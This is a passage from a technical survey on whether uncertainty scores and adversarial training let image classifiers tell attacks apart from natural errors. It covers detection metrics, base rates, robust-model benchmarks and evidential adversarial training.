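In theory, mutual information should be low for ambiguous images, but with dropout, its AUROC is higher for ambiguous images than for attacked ones on both datasets. This seems to conflict with Smith and Gal's finding that mutual information stayed roughly flat along ambiguous blends of two digits, but the results may be compatible because AUROC depends only on ranking. If clear digits have almost no mutual information, a tiny but consistent increase for ambiguous ones is enough for a high AUROC. The ensemble on Fashion-MNIST fits the theory best,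 with an AUROC of 0.57 for ambiguous images and 0.76 for corrupted ones.

The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC well below 0.5 for ambiguous images, so by this measure they are more typical than ordinary images. An operator could combine the distance with entropy. High entropy at a short distance suggests ambiguity, and a long distance suggests unfamiliarity. But this would not single out attacks, because the distance's AUROC for attacks lies between its AUROCs for corrupted and invalid images on both datasets.

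These values don't directly measure how much attacked and corrupted images overlap. However, a score that was consistently higher for attacks than for corrupted images would also have a higher AUROC for attacks, and dropout mutual information has a lower one. The test sets also included images that the networks classified correctly, so they match the table's rows only roughly.

Few studies score natural errors and successful attacks on the same model. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) compares its own method with softmax confidence and the Trust Score, another published measure. All three found natural errors about equally well. But in one experiment with the basic iterative method, the AUROC for detecting attacks was 0.976 for the new method, 0.561 for the Trust Score and 0.144 for softmax confidence. This means softmax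 confidence was higher for the attacked image than for the clean one in about 86% of pairs. Softmax confidence was the best of the three at detecting DeepFool on CIFAR-10, however, which fits the earlier finding that attacks stopping at the network's decision boundary leave its prediction uncertain.

The adversarially trained network that Sournac and colleagues tested was also better at flagging natural errors than errors under attack. Its AUROC was 0.868 on clean images, 0.851 on corrupted images and 0.777 on attacked images.

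Both papers test natural and attacked errors separately. A direct test would use successful attacks as positives and natural errors as negatives. *UQGAN* (2022) has a suitable design. It trains a second classifier on the uncertainty scores to sort inputs into correctly classified, misclassified and unfamiliar. Adding successful attacks as a fourth class would show how often this classifier confuses them with the other three classes.

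### Unfamiliarity and intent

High epistemic uncertainty is at best a sign that an input is unfamiliar. A dirty lens or a product released after training can make an image unfamiliar without any attack, so high uncertainty doesn't establish that someone tried to fool the model.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) treats this overlap as an advantage. It uses a single confidence score to detect both attacks and out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the training data. *AEGIS* also predicts that both will lower the evidence and raise the epistemic score. Such a score suits a filter that should stop both, but the better it detects both, the less a high value helps an operator tell them apart.

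Glazunov (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, accepts that one score can't distinguish attacked images from out-of-distribution ones and adds a second step. His detector is a variational autoencoder trained on the same data as the classifier. It samples several latent codes for an image and measures how much the image's log-likelihood varies between them. A large variation suggests that the image lies in a "hole", a part of the latent space that training images rarely occupy. Both attacked and out-of-distribution images tend to lie in holes.

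For these images, the second step uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to move the code towards a more probable region, then decodes it again. If this changes the decoded image's similarity to the input by more than a threshold, the algorithm reports an attack. Otherwise it reports an outlier. On MNIST, the similarity changed by 0.37 to 0.42 for attacks on the autoencoder and by only 0.05 to 0.07 for unfamiliar images. For attacks on a separate classifier, it changed by 0.01 to 0.09, so Glazunov concludes that this measure can't separate them from unfamiliar images. The method can therefore recognise attacks on the autoencoder, but not attacks on the classifier that the autoencoder was supposed to protect.

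More encouraging evidence comes from *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which splits epistemic uncertainty into conflict and ignorance for models that answer questions about images in text. The method treats features just before the output layer as evidence for or against each possible output. Conflict is high when strong evidence points both ways, and ignorance is high when evidence is lacking. Hallucinations, where the text doesn't match the image, tended to have high conflict, while out-of-distribution failures tended to have high ignorance. In certain layers, the scores distinguished these two from each other and from adversarial inputs and jailbreaks (attempts to elicit harmful output).

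This shows that a finer split of uncertainty can help identify the cause of a failure. It is weaker evidence that the split can identify an attacker. The four categories necessarily contain different inputs, so some of the separation may come from the choice of images and prompts. An attacker who knew which layers mattered could also try to imitate another category.

Papers also add to the confusion by using the word "adversarial" inconsistently. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) supports the link between uncertainty and adversarial robustness with two pictures from ImageNet-A. A standard network misclassified them with confidences of 86.9% and 94.95%, while an uncertainty-aware network also misclassified them, but with confidences of only 32.93% and 3.96%. But ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. By the definitions used here, the networks'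 mistakes on them are natural errors, so they can't show how either network would behave under attack.

A confident attack causes the opposite problem, because it looks like a correct prediction. If all the plausible models are confident of the wrong label, no combination of the three scores can separate the attack from a correct prediction made with the same confidence. Attacks lowered entropy in Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs test, and *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) finds that they also lower the predictive entropy of CLIP, a larger and newer model, on most of 16 datasets. An operator who reviewed the most uncertain inputs first would then tend to see natural errors before attacks.

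### When attacks are rare

In the earlier example with one attack per 1,000 inputs, a detector with 90% detection and a false positive rate of 5% was right in fewer than 2% of its alarms. More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flagged inputs that are attacks is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

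Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises the share of alarms that are real attacks to only about 8%. Among 100,000 inputs, the detector then flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 other inputs. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real.

Natural errors make this worse if the 1% applies only to correctly classified images. Suppose the network misclassifies 5% of the untouched inputs and the detector flags 30% of those errors. It then flags about 1,499 natural errors and 949 correct predictions along with the 90 attacks, so attacks make up only 3.5% of the alarms.

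AUROC is a poor guide here because it averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. For example, a detector that scores 60% of attacks above every clean image and the remaining 40% at random has an AUROC of 0.80. A second detector, whose scores are normally distributed with equal spread for attacked and clean images, can also have an AUROC of 0.80. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first catches 60% of attacks and the second about 3%.

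Glazunov's results on SVHN show that AUROC and the false positive rate at 80% detection can rank attacks differently. His detector had a higher AUROC for the single-step attack (0.867) than for the saliency map attack (0.828), but catching 80% of the attacked images also required a higher false positive rate (24.1% versus 17.3%). On MNIST, the detector's AUROC for the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.922, with a false positive rate of 11.7% at 80% detection. All three false positive rates are too high if attacks are rare. Even at 11.7%, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real if one input in 1,000 were an attack.

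Measuring a low false positive rate also requires a large test set. With 10,000 clean images, a rate of 0.1% means about ten false alarms, and chance alone could easily change that number to seven or thirteen.

Papers also differ in which inputs they count as positives. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) counts correct predictions as positives, so the false positive rate it reports at a 95% true positive rate is the share of natural errors that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of correct predictions. An attack-detection paper would normally call this a miss rate.

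### Sensitivity to small changes

Attack methods can also help find natural errors. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, perturb every test input on purpose and measure how much the prediction changes. Their method is for two-class problems and uses one trained network:

1. Pretend that the input belongs to a fixed class, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
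2. Move the input forwards and backwards along the sign of that gradient, in evenly spaced steps up to a maximum size.
3. Run each copy through the network and compute the mutual information of the predictions.

The formula is the usual one, but it averages over copies of the input instead of plausible models. The result mainly measures the margin, or how close the input is to the decision boundary. For example, let the probability of class 1 be $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and suppose the largest steps change $s$ by 2 in either direction. An input on the boundary has $s = 0$, so the two copies at the largest steps get probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, and averaging over them gives a mutual information of 0.33 nats. At $s = 6$, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.9997, and the mutual information is 0.006 nats.

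Alarab and Prakoonwit tested the method on recognising illicit Bitcoin transactions. Its AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones was 0.80, compared with at most 0.75 for MC dropout and two other methods. On Ethereum accounts it was 0.88, again the highest of the four. They had tuned the maximum step size to maximise this AUROC on validation data. The method also marked more correct predictions as uncertain, which they consider acceptable because a person can check those cases.

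So sensitivity to perturbation can be a sign of natural error, and closeness to the boundary isn't evidence of an attack. Like entropy, the score would probably catch attacks that stop just past the boundary and miss those that continue well beyond it.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, perturb the model instead of the input. Their alternative to uncertainty estimation, robustness quantification, measures how much epistemic uncertainty there could be before the model's prediction changed, rather than how much uncertainty there is. They argue that the two measures are complementary signs of an unreliable prediction.

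In a follow-up, *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), they give a simple formula for one version. It applies to generative classifiers, which learn the joint probability $P(c,x)$ of a class $c$ and features $x$. Mix the learned distribution with a share $\epsilon$ of any other distribution. The worst choice puts all its weight on the runner-up class with exactly these features. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the top two classes, the prediction changes once $\epsilon$ exceeds $(1-\epsilon)\Delta$, so the robustness is

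$$\epsilon^* = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

In this version, robustness also depends on how common the input is, so it can differ even when entropy is the same. Suppose a patient with common symptoms has joint probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 for two diseases, and a patient with a rare combination of symptoms has 0.0002 and 0.0001. The model gives the more likely disease a probability of 2/3 in both cases, so the entropy is equal, but the robustness is 0.048 for the common case and 0.0001 for the rare one.

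The 2025 experiments used 14 real tabular datasets and a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that features are independent within each class. Detavernier and De Bock ranked the test cases by uncertainty and by robustness, then took a weighted average of the two ranks, with the weight fitted on the training data. They scored each ranking by the average accuracy on the remaining cases as the system rejected more and more of the least reliable ones. With entropy and the version of robustness described above, the combined ranking beat both individual rankings on eight datasets, tied on one and lost on five.

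Most gains on this measure were small, but a small gain can still come with a large difference at a particular rejection rate. On breast cancer data, the combination raised the average only from 0.9968 to 0.9978, but it more than halved the share of errors at a rejection rate of 10%.

Mutual information benefited less from being combined with the same robustness measure, and the combination beat both components on only four of the 14 datasets. Mutual information was also worse than expected entropy at ranking natural errors on 11 of the datasets, as would be expected if most of these errors come from overlapping classes. A score chosen for detecting attacks because it excludes ambiguity may therefore be poor at finding natural errors.

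None of these 2025 experiments involved attacks, and the formula doesn't apply directly to ordinary image classifiers, which learn only the probability of a label given an image. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) proposes a version for any probabilistic classifier of that type, and that version could in principle be tested on attacked images.

### Whether the cause matters

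Perhaps a system doesn't need to determine why a prediction is unreliable. Accepting a wrong label does the same immediate harm whether or not an attacker caused the error. Weiss and Tonella describe a supervisor, a component that discards predictions with high uncertainty and starts a safe fallback, such as stopping a car at the roadside or passing an image to a person. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) similarly describes evaluating a system on ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs together as more realistic than evaluating it on each separately.

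With natural errors included, only 3.5% of the flagged inputs in the base-rate example were attacks. But if all the attacks succeeded, about 63% of the flagged predictions were wrong, so the system was usually right to withhold them.

A system that ignores the cause of an error when it abstains may still need scores designed for different causes, because one score may not work for every kind of error. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), the Mahalanobis distance was sometimes slightly better at detecting out-of-distribution images than a network trained to estimate confidence, but it was considerably worse at finding natural errors. Weiss and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off and recommend using several different supervisors.

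The cause also affects what should happen after the system abstains. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cancer in ultrasound images. If the patient has an implant that was rare in the training data, an expert should label the image, and the label can improve the next version of the network. If the image is ambiguous, a probability is a useful answer and can help the patient decide on further tests. If the image isn't an ultrasound at all, the system should refuse to answer and raise an alert. An attack would instead call for an investigation into where the image came from.

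Attacks also differ from natural errors because an attacker can keep trying. If a detector misses 10% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who submits ten altered images has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. An error rate measured on ordinary inputs doesn't account for this, even if the system is good at abstaining on them. But repeated attempts could also expose the attacker, because nine rejected versions of the same photograph from one account are much better evidence of intent than the uncertainty of any single image.

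## Whether adversarial training keeps uncertainty estimates reliable

Abstaining on uncertain inputs helps against an attacker only if the uncertainty score stays informative when the attacker tries to distort it. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this, because it counts each label as right or wrong regardless of whether the system would have been too uncertain to use it. Adversarial training is designed to improve robust accuracy, so its effect on the uncertainty score has to be tested separately.

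### Confident errors and needless rejections

An attack can produce low uncertainty on a wrong answer or high uncertainty on a right one. Suppose the system rejects inputs with high uncertainty and a person reviews them. If a wrong answer has low uncertainty, the system acts on it without review, and the error may go unnoticed. If a right answer has high uncertainty, the reviewer spends time confirming a correct label.

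One needless review takes little time, but many can keep reviewers from checking the images that need it. For example, a system might classify 10,000 images a day and reject 500 of them, with reviewers who can check 600. If an attacker pushes another 1,000 correctly classified images over the threshold, the reviewers can check only 40% of the queue. Unless they can tell which rejections the attacker caused, about 300 of the original 500 images go unchecked. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue, but the system would then accept more wrong answers.

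Reviewers may also stop taking the warnings seriously. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) notes that widespread high uncertainty could lead people to disregard the system's outputs. *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks* (Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues, 2026) lists unnecessary interventions and delayed diagnoses among the other consequences.

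### The argument that robust training protects the score

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024 preprint, published in a journal in 2026), Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues argue that training a model against misclassification already protects its uncertainty estimates. They measure this protection by the uncertainty span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce by altering an image within the perturbation limit. When the span is small, an attacker can neither raise nor lower the entropy much.

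Their theory covers two classes and unlimited training data, which removes epistemic uncertainty. Let $z$ be the true probability that an image belongs to class A, and $q$ the probability that the network gives to A. Ordinary training minimises

$$-z\log q-(1-z)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q=z$, so the ideal network is calibrated. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of whichever label the image carries. If the attack can always lower it by $b$, the loss becomes

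$$-z\log(q-b)-(1-z)\log(1-q-b)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q=z-b(2z-1)$, which is closer to 1/2 than $z$ is. With $z=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, for example, the network should output 0.82, which raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.471 nats. Adversarial training should therefore make a network underconfident.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that, with two classes, a network that keeps attacked images from reaching the decision boundary also limits how far an attacker can raise their entropy, because entropy is highest at the boundary. They also conclude that, because the network starts with higher entropy, an attacker must lower it by more to reach a given value.

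Both conclusions are plausible, but neither shows that the score remains useful. An attacker who wants an image rejected only has to raise its entropy above the rejection threshold, which doesn't require reaching the decision boundary. If the system rejects anything above 0.5 nats, lowering the probability of the predicted class to just under 0.8 is enough. Higher starting entropy isn't an advantage in itself either, because an engineer who sets the threshold using clean images would set it higher for an underconfident network.

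The derivation also explains little about clear images. If an image can have only one label, then $z=1$ and the second term of the loss disappears. The remaining term keeps falling until $q=1$, so with a fixed $b$ the theory predicts no underconfidence. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are close to this case. If robust networks are underconfident on them, the cause is probably something else, such as a failure to fit all the perturbed training images. Ledda and colleagues describe the theory as a guide rather than a final account, since it also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

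### Tests on 23 robust models

Ledda and colleagues measured the span of 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet models from RobustBench, using 8,000 test images from each dataset and the usual $\ell_\infty$ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30 nats, the models' average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, excluding one model whose result they mark as unreliable. On ImageNet, where the maximum entropy is 6.91 nats, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 nats.

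Higher robust accuracy correlated slightly with a smaller span in the models tested. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy, 71.07%, had a span of 0.368, but a model with only 52.48% had a smaller span, 0.335, and one with 63.89% had the largest, 0.920. A small span also doesn't guarantee that entropy is useful for deciding which images to reject. The model with the span of 0.335 had some of the highest entropy on clean images, and a network that gave every image the same entropy would have a span of zero even though its score couldn't separate any image from another.

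The tests confirm that robust models tend to be underconfident. On clean images, average accuracy exceeded average confidence for 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, by 9 to 39 percentage points. Even after an attack that lowered entropy, only five of the 15 became overconfident. Half of the ImageNet models became overconfident after this attack, one of them by 28 points.

This seems to conflict with Wu, Wang and Chen's finding in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2024) that robust models tend to be well calibrated. The answer may depend on whether calibration is measured on clean or attacked images. One of the strongest CIFAR-10 models in the tests by Ledda and colleagues classifies about 93% of clean images correctly, with an average confidence of roughly 66%. That confidence is much too low for clean images but close to the model's 71% accuracy on attacked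 images.

None of the 23 models is an ordinary network, so these tests can't show how much of the protection comes from adversarial training. A smaller experiment compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. The average span was 2.64 nats for the ordinary network and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one, out of a maximum of 3.04. The two networks have different architectures, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

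Robust models did much worse when they had to recognise unfamiliar objects. Ledda and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from ten classes that the networks had never seen, and used entropy to tell them apart. Without an attack, six robust networks had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.84. When an attack lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images, five of them fell to between 0.64 and 0.68. The sixth fell to 0.348, which means it was usually more certain about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Ledda and colleagues describe these results as a deterioration, but not the complete failure seen in undefended networks, which understates how badly the sixth network did.

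All these results depend on attacks that follow gradients, which can fail when a model's gradients are masked. Ledda and colleagues discount their best CIFAR-10 result, a span of 0.149, for this reason. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that badly miscalibrated confidence in language models can also mask gradients and make a model look more robust than it is. The apparent gain disappeared once the evaluation rescaled the model's confidence.

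### Lower confidence without a new label

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They report that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to attacks that reduce confidence without changing the predicted class. Across seven datasets and six architectures, their attacks outperformed the previous best in 14 of the 15 combinations tested.

The two papers are mostly compatible. Ledda and colleagues claim that adversarial training reduces how far an attacker can move the uncertainty, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues claim that the remaining movement is still enough to cause harm. Some of that harm is not visible in the RobustBench averages. In four of the CIFAR-10 models, the attack that raised entropy left some images near 0.1 nats and moved others to about 1.6, the entropy of an even split between five classes. An operator would have to review the second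 group even though the average span of these models was only 0.55 to 0.82.

The theory's restriction to two classes also matters here. Suppose a network with ten classes assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right class and divides the rest evenly, which gives an entropy of 0.31 nats. An attack that lowers the 0.95 to 0.40 and spreads the difference evenly over the other nine classes raises the entropy to 1.99 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30. The right class still leads by a wide margin, so the prediction would count as correct in robust accuracy, and preventing label changes would not prevent this rise in entropy.

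Martínez-Martínez and colleagues therefore propose underconfidence adversarial training, which replaces the misclassification attacks usually used in training with attacks that lower confidence. On CIFAR-10, it was the most robust of the compared defences against every underconfidence attack. Against misclassification attacks, it matched or beat adversarial training with half as many gradient steps. The same researchers designed both the new attacks and the defence, so a test with independent attacks would be stronger evidence. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Teo, Cao and Lin (2025) had already proposed training on examples that expose underconfidence to improve calibration, and noted that research had rarely addressed underconfidence.

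This counts against the claim by Ledda and colleagues that uncertainty attacks need no special defence. Ordinary adversarial training may be enough where needless rejections cause little trouble, but a hospital with few reviewers for rejected cases may have good reason to train against attacks that lower confidence as well.

### Measuring accuracy and ranking together

To reject the right inputs, a system needs its errors to be more uncertain than its correct answers, and neither the span nor average confidence measures this. Huang, Xu and Wang (2026) tested it more directly in *Using Adversarial Training to Improve Uncertainty Quantification*. They found that existing uncertainty methods could not reliably identify errors caused by attacks, and that adversarial training improved error detection on both clean and attacked images.

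That is evidence that adversarial training is better than none. The July 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues compares adversarial training methods. It treats each network as a selective classifier, which may withhold a prediction when its uncertainty is high. They trained two architectures, a large WideResNet and a smaller ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For each method they used four kinds of data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping or masking) and three random seeds. Within each comparison, only the training objective and its settings varied.

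Their main measure is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts. Generalized risk is the share of *all* inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. AUGRC averages this risk over every coverage from 0 to 100%, so lower is better. If $e$ is the error rate and AUROC is the probability that a random error is more uncertain than a random correct answer, then

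$$\text{AUGRC}=\frac{e^2}{2}+e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

For a network that is right half the time, AUGRC is 0.125 with a perfect ranking and 0.25 with a random one. Papers usually multiply these values by 100. Under the formula, a more accurate network also gets a lower AUGRC at the same AUROC, so AUGRC is not a pure measure of uncertainty.

### Robust accuracy and uncertainty in the benchmark

The correlation between robustness and AUGRC was weak. Sournac and colleagues average each measure over clean images and images under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, plain adversarial training had an average accuracy of 68.05% and an AUGRC of 7.85. IKL-AT, a newer method that also penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions, had a higher accuracy, 69.90%, but a worse AUGRC, 8.00. TRADES-AWP was the best existing method on both measures, with 70.29% and 7.68. It combines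 TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against consistency under attack, with AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking, so it helps to look at them separately. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the larger network with basic augmentation. The AUROC values are calculated from the formula above, not reported. The next part explains EV-AT, the new method.

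| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 2.79 | 12.32 | 0.87 | 0.975 |
| Plain with AWP | 85.28% | 53.57% | 2.96 | 11.64 | 0.85 | 0.965 |
| TRADES | 84.53% | 52.92% | 3.83 | 12.82 | 0.80 | 0.930 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 3.58 | 11.26 | 0.81 | 0.939 |
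| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 3.48 | 11.27 | 0.81 | 0.932 |
| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 2.20 | 10.70 | 0.86 | 0.970 |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT are more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training, but they rank errors less well. This supports Sournac and colleagues' warning that a gain in robust accuracy can come with a worse uncertainty score. Their own measure, AUGRC, partly hides the problem. Under AutoAttack, TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT have the lowest (best) AUGRC of the existing methods in the table because their higher accuracy more than makes up for the worse ranking.

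The AUROCs under AutoAttack look surprisingly high, likely because AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image whenever all its attacks fail. The network's correct answers then come from unaltered images and its errors from altered ones, which makes them easier to separate. PGD alters every image, including those the network still classifies correctly. The AUROCs in the table may therefore overstate performance in a system where an attacker controls all the inputs.

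Even a high AUROC can leave too many errors among the most confident predictions. With an augmentation called AugMix, Sournac and colleagues measured what share of inputs a system could accept under AutoAttack while keeping errors to at most 5% of the accepted predictions. The share was 26% for TRADES-AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF, another recent method. If confidence had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, the same networks could have accepted between 53% and 58%, so confident errors kept the system from accepting more than half of the usable predictions. In the review example, people would have to check at least 74% of the attacked images.

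### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues designed evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) to improve accuracy and uncertainty together. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, as in the evidential networks described earlier, and each training step works as follows:

1. The network turns a clean image into evidence for each class, which gives the Dirichlet parameters $\alpha_c$.
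2. A PGD search looks for the allowed perturbation that changes the logarithms of these parameters the most. It doesn't use the correct label.
3. The optimiser updates the network to lower two terms: the evidential loss on the clean image, and the difference between the clean and the perturbed parameters.

With $\eta=\log\alpha$ for the clean image and $\eta'$ for the perturbed one, the training objective is

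$$L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha,y)+\beta\,D(\eta,\eta')$$

Here $\beta$ weights the second term, and $D$ is a modified Kullback-Leibler divergence that is also the target of the search in step 2.

The logarithm matters because it measures relative change. Suppose the parameters sum to 100. Lowering the leading class's parameter from 91 to 82 and raising another's from 1 to 10 both change a parameter by 9, but the second change makes that class ten times as probable. The logarithms change by 0.10 and 2.30, respectively. If no entry of $\eta$ moves by more than $\rho$, no parameter changes by more than a factor of $e^\rho$, and neither does their sum, so the class probabilities change by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho=0.1$, this limits increases to about 11% for the parameters and 22% for the probabilities.

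Stable probabilities also mean stable entropy, but the guarantee is loose. With ten classes, the paper's bound allows the entropy to change by up to 0.54 nats when a tenth of the probability moves between classes. The guarantee also applies only where training has kept the change in probabilities small, so it doesn't cover images on which the attack still works, where uncertainty should be high.

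Averaged over the four augmentations, EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for TRADES-AWP. These accuracies are the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, EV-AT also beat IKL-AT, with an accuracy of 82.96% against 81.37% and an AUGRC of 2.49 against 3.56.

The AUROCs in the table suggest that EV-AT improved both accuracy and ranking over TRADES-AWP. Its gain over plain adversarial training seems to be almost entirely in accuracy. The AUROC under AutoAttack was 0.970 for EV-AT and 0.975 for plain training, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Plain training was slightly ahead with the Cutout augmentation (0.971 against 0.961) and slightly behind with AutoAugment (0.957 against 0.972). EV-AT therefore avoids the loss of ranking quality that came with TRADES and IKL-AT, but there is little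 evidence that it ranks errors better than plain adversarial training, the oldest method in the comparison.

Further experiments, all with AugMix, show which parts of EV-AT matter:

| Version | Average accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.51% | 6.67 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy attack in step 2 | 71.26% | 6.38 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy loss on clean images | 69.56% | 7.88 |
| Without AWP | 68.46% | 8.21 |
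| Comparing $\alpha$ instead of $\log\alpha$ | 67.32% | 10.26 |
| Without the second term | 20.11% | 37.67 |

An ordinary attack gave EV-AT a slightly better AUGRC than a perturbation aimed at the evidence, so targeting the evidence does not explain the improved uncertainty score. The comparison in log space mattered much more, as did AWP, which EV-AT borrows from earlier work. Without AWP, the AUGRC was worse than the 7.93 of plain adversarial training with the same augmentation.

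The benchmark also can't show whether epistemic uncertainty is more reliable under attack, because EV-AT rejects inputs by their total uncertainty.

### Dirichlet and Bayesian models without adversarial training

The last row of the table shows that a Dirichlet output gives little protection by itself. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, also describe evidential networks as particularly prone to overconfident errors on attacked inputs. Their method leaves the trained network unchanged and creates several versions of an input that should have the same label. It then measures how much the network's representations of them disagree and uses the disagreement to adjust the uncertainty. They report that the system then accepted up to about 90% fewer attacked inputs and up to about 55% fewer out-of-distribution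 inputs. These are the best cases over many datasets and attacks, so typical reductions were smaller.

Attacks on Dirichlet uncertainty scores go back to *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), which distinguished attacks on the label from attacks on the uncertainty and tested scores including mutual information. Later studies of attacks on uncertainty have mostly used entropy or confidence from a single network.

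In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) find that Bayesian neural networks are vulnerable to relatively simple PGD attacks, although averaging over many plausible models should make them more robust. They accept a theoretical result that, with unlimited data, the gradients an attacker needs vanish on the data manifold, but find that this doesn't protect real networks. They tested four ways of approximating the posterior, including MC dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks made the averaged prediction wrong, and rejecting inputs by predictive entropy failed even though the attacks had targeted only accuracy.

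Gal and Smith's attack on an HMC model may have been too weak, because it never targeted the averaged prediction, which Feng and colleagues recommend attacking directly. Feng and colleagues also re-examined several studies that had reported robust Bayesian networks, including Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs test, and attribute the apparent robustness to implementation errors. Mutual information had only a modest advantage in that test, with an AUROC of about 0.7, and this criticism makes the result even weaker evidence.

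Attacks could also make Bayesian networks reject images needlessly. Feng and colleagues tested the networks on rejecting unfamiliar images, such as clothing shown to a network trained on digits. Under attack, the networks rejected mainly familiar images, which they should have accepted.

Averaging over models therefore does not replace adversarial training, though the two could be combined. Researchers have proposed ways to train Bayesian networks on perturbed inputs, but Ledda and colleagues note that few people working on adversarial training use Bayesian models. Robust networks with a principled measure of epistemic uncertainty are hard to find as a result, and almost all the evidence on robust training and uncertainty concerns the entropy of a single network's predictions.

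## Training on perturbations that raise uncertainty

Researchers have also used uncertainty in adversarial training to decide what the network trains on. One approach keeps every training image and changes only the goal of the perturbation, which is to raise the network's uncertainty instead of its loss.

### Two goals for the same search

Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, proposed maximising predictive entropy. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the usual perturbation and theirs are

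$$\delta_{\text{loss}}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big), \qquad \delta_{\text{entropy}}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} H\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The search is ordinary PGD using the gradient of the entropy instead of the loss. It starts from the clean image and takes a random number of steps, which spreads the perturbed images between the original and the decision boundary. The entropy objective contains no label, so the search could also run on unlabelled images. Training still requires the label, because the network learns to assign the perturbed image to its original class. A second version trains on the clean image as well as the perturbed one.

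Pagliardini and colleagues motivate the idea with epistemic uncertainty. If plausible models disagree about an input, training on that input should rule some of them out. But their main experiments use a single network, so they maximise total uncertainty and can't measure disagreement between models.

### Stopping at the boundary

A one-dimensional example shows how the two goals differ. Suppose a two-class network gives the right label probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the logit, the network's raw score. An input starts at $s=2$, where $p$ is 0.88, and the perturbation can move $s$ by up to 3.

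The loss, $-\log p$, rises whenever $s$ falls. Maximising it uses the whole budget and ends at $s=-1$, where $p$ is 0.27 and the network predicts the wrong class. The entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,p\,(1-p)$$

Lowering $s$ raises the entropy while $s$ is positive and reduces it once $s$ is negative. At $s=0$, where $p$ is 0.50, the entropy's rate of change is zero, so the search stops with a third of the budget unused.

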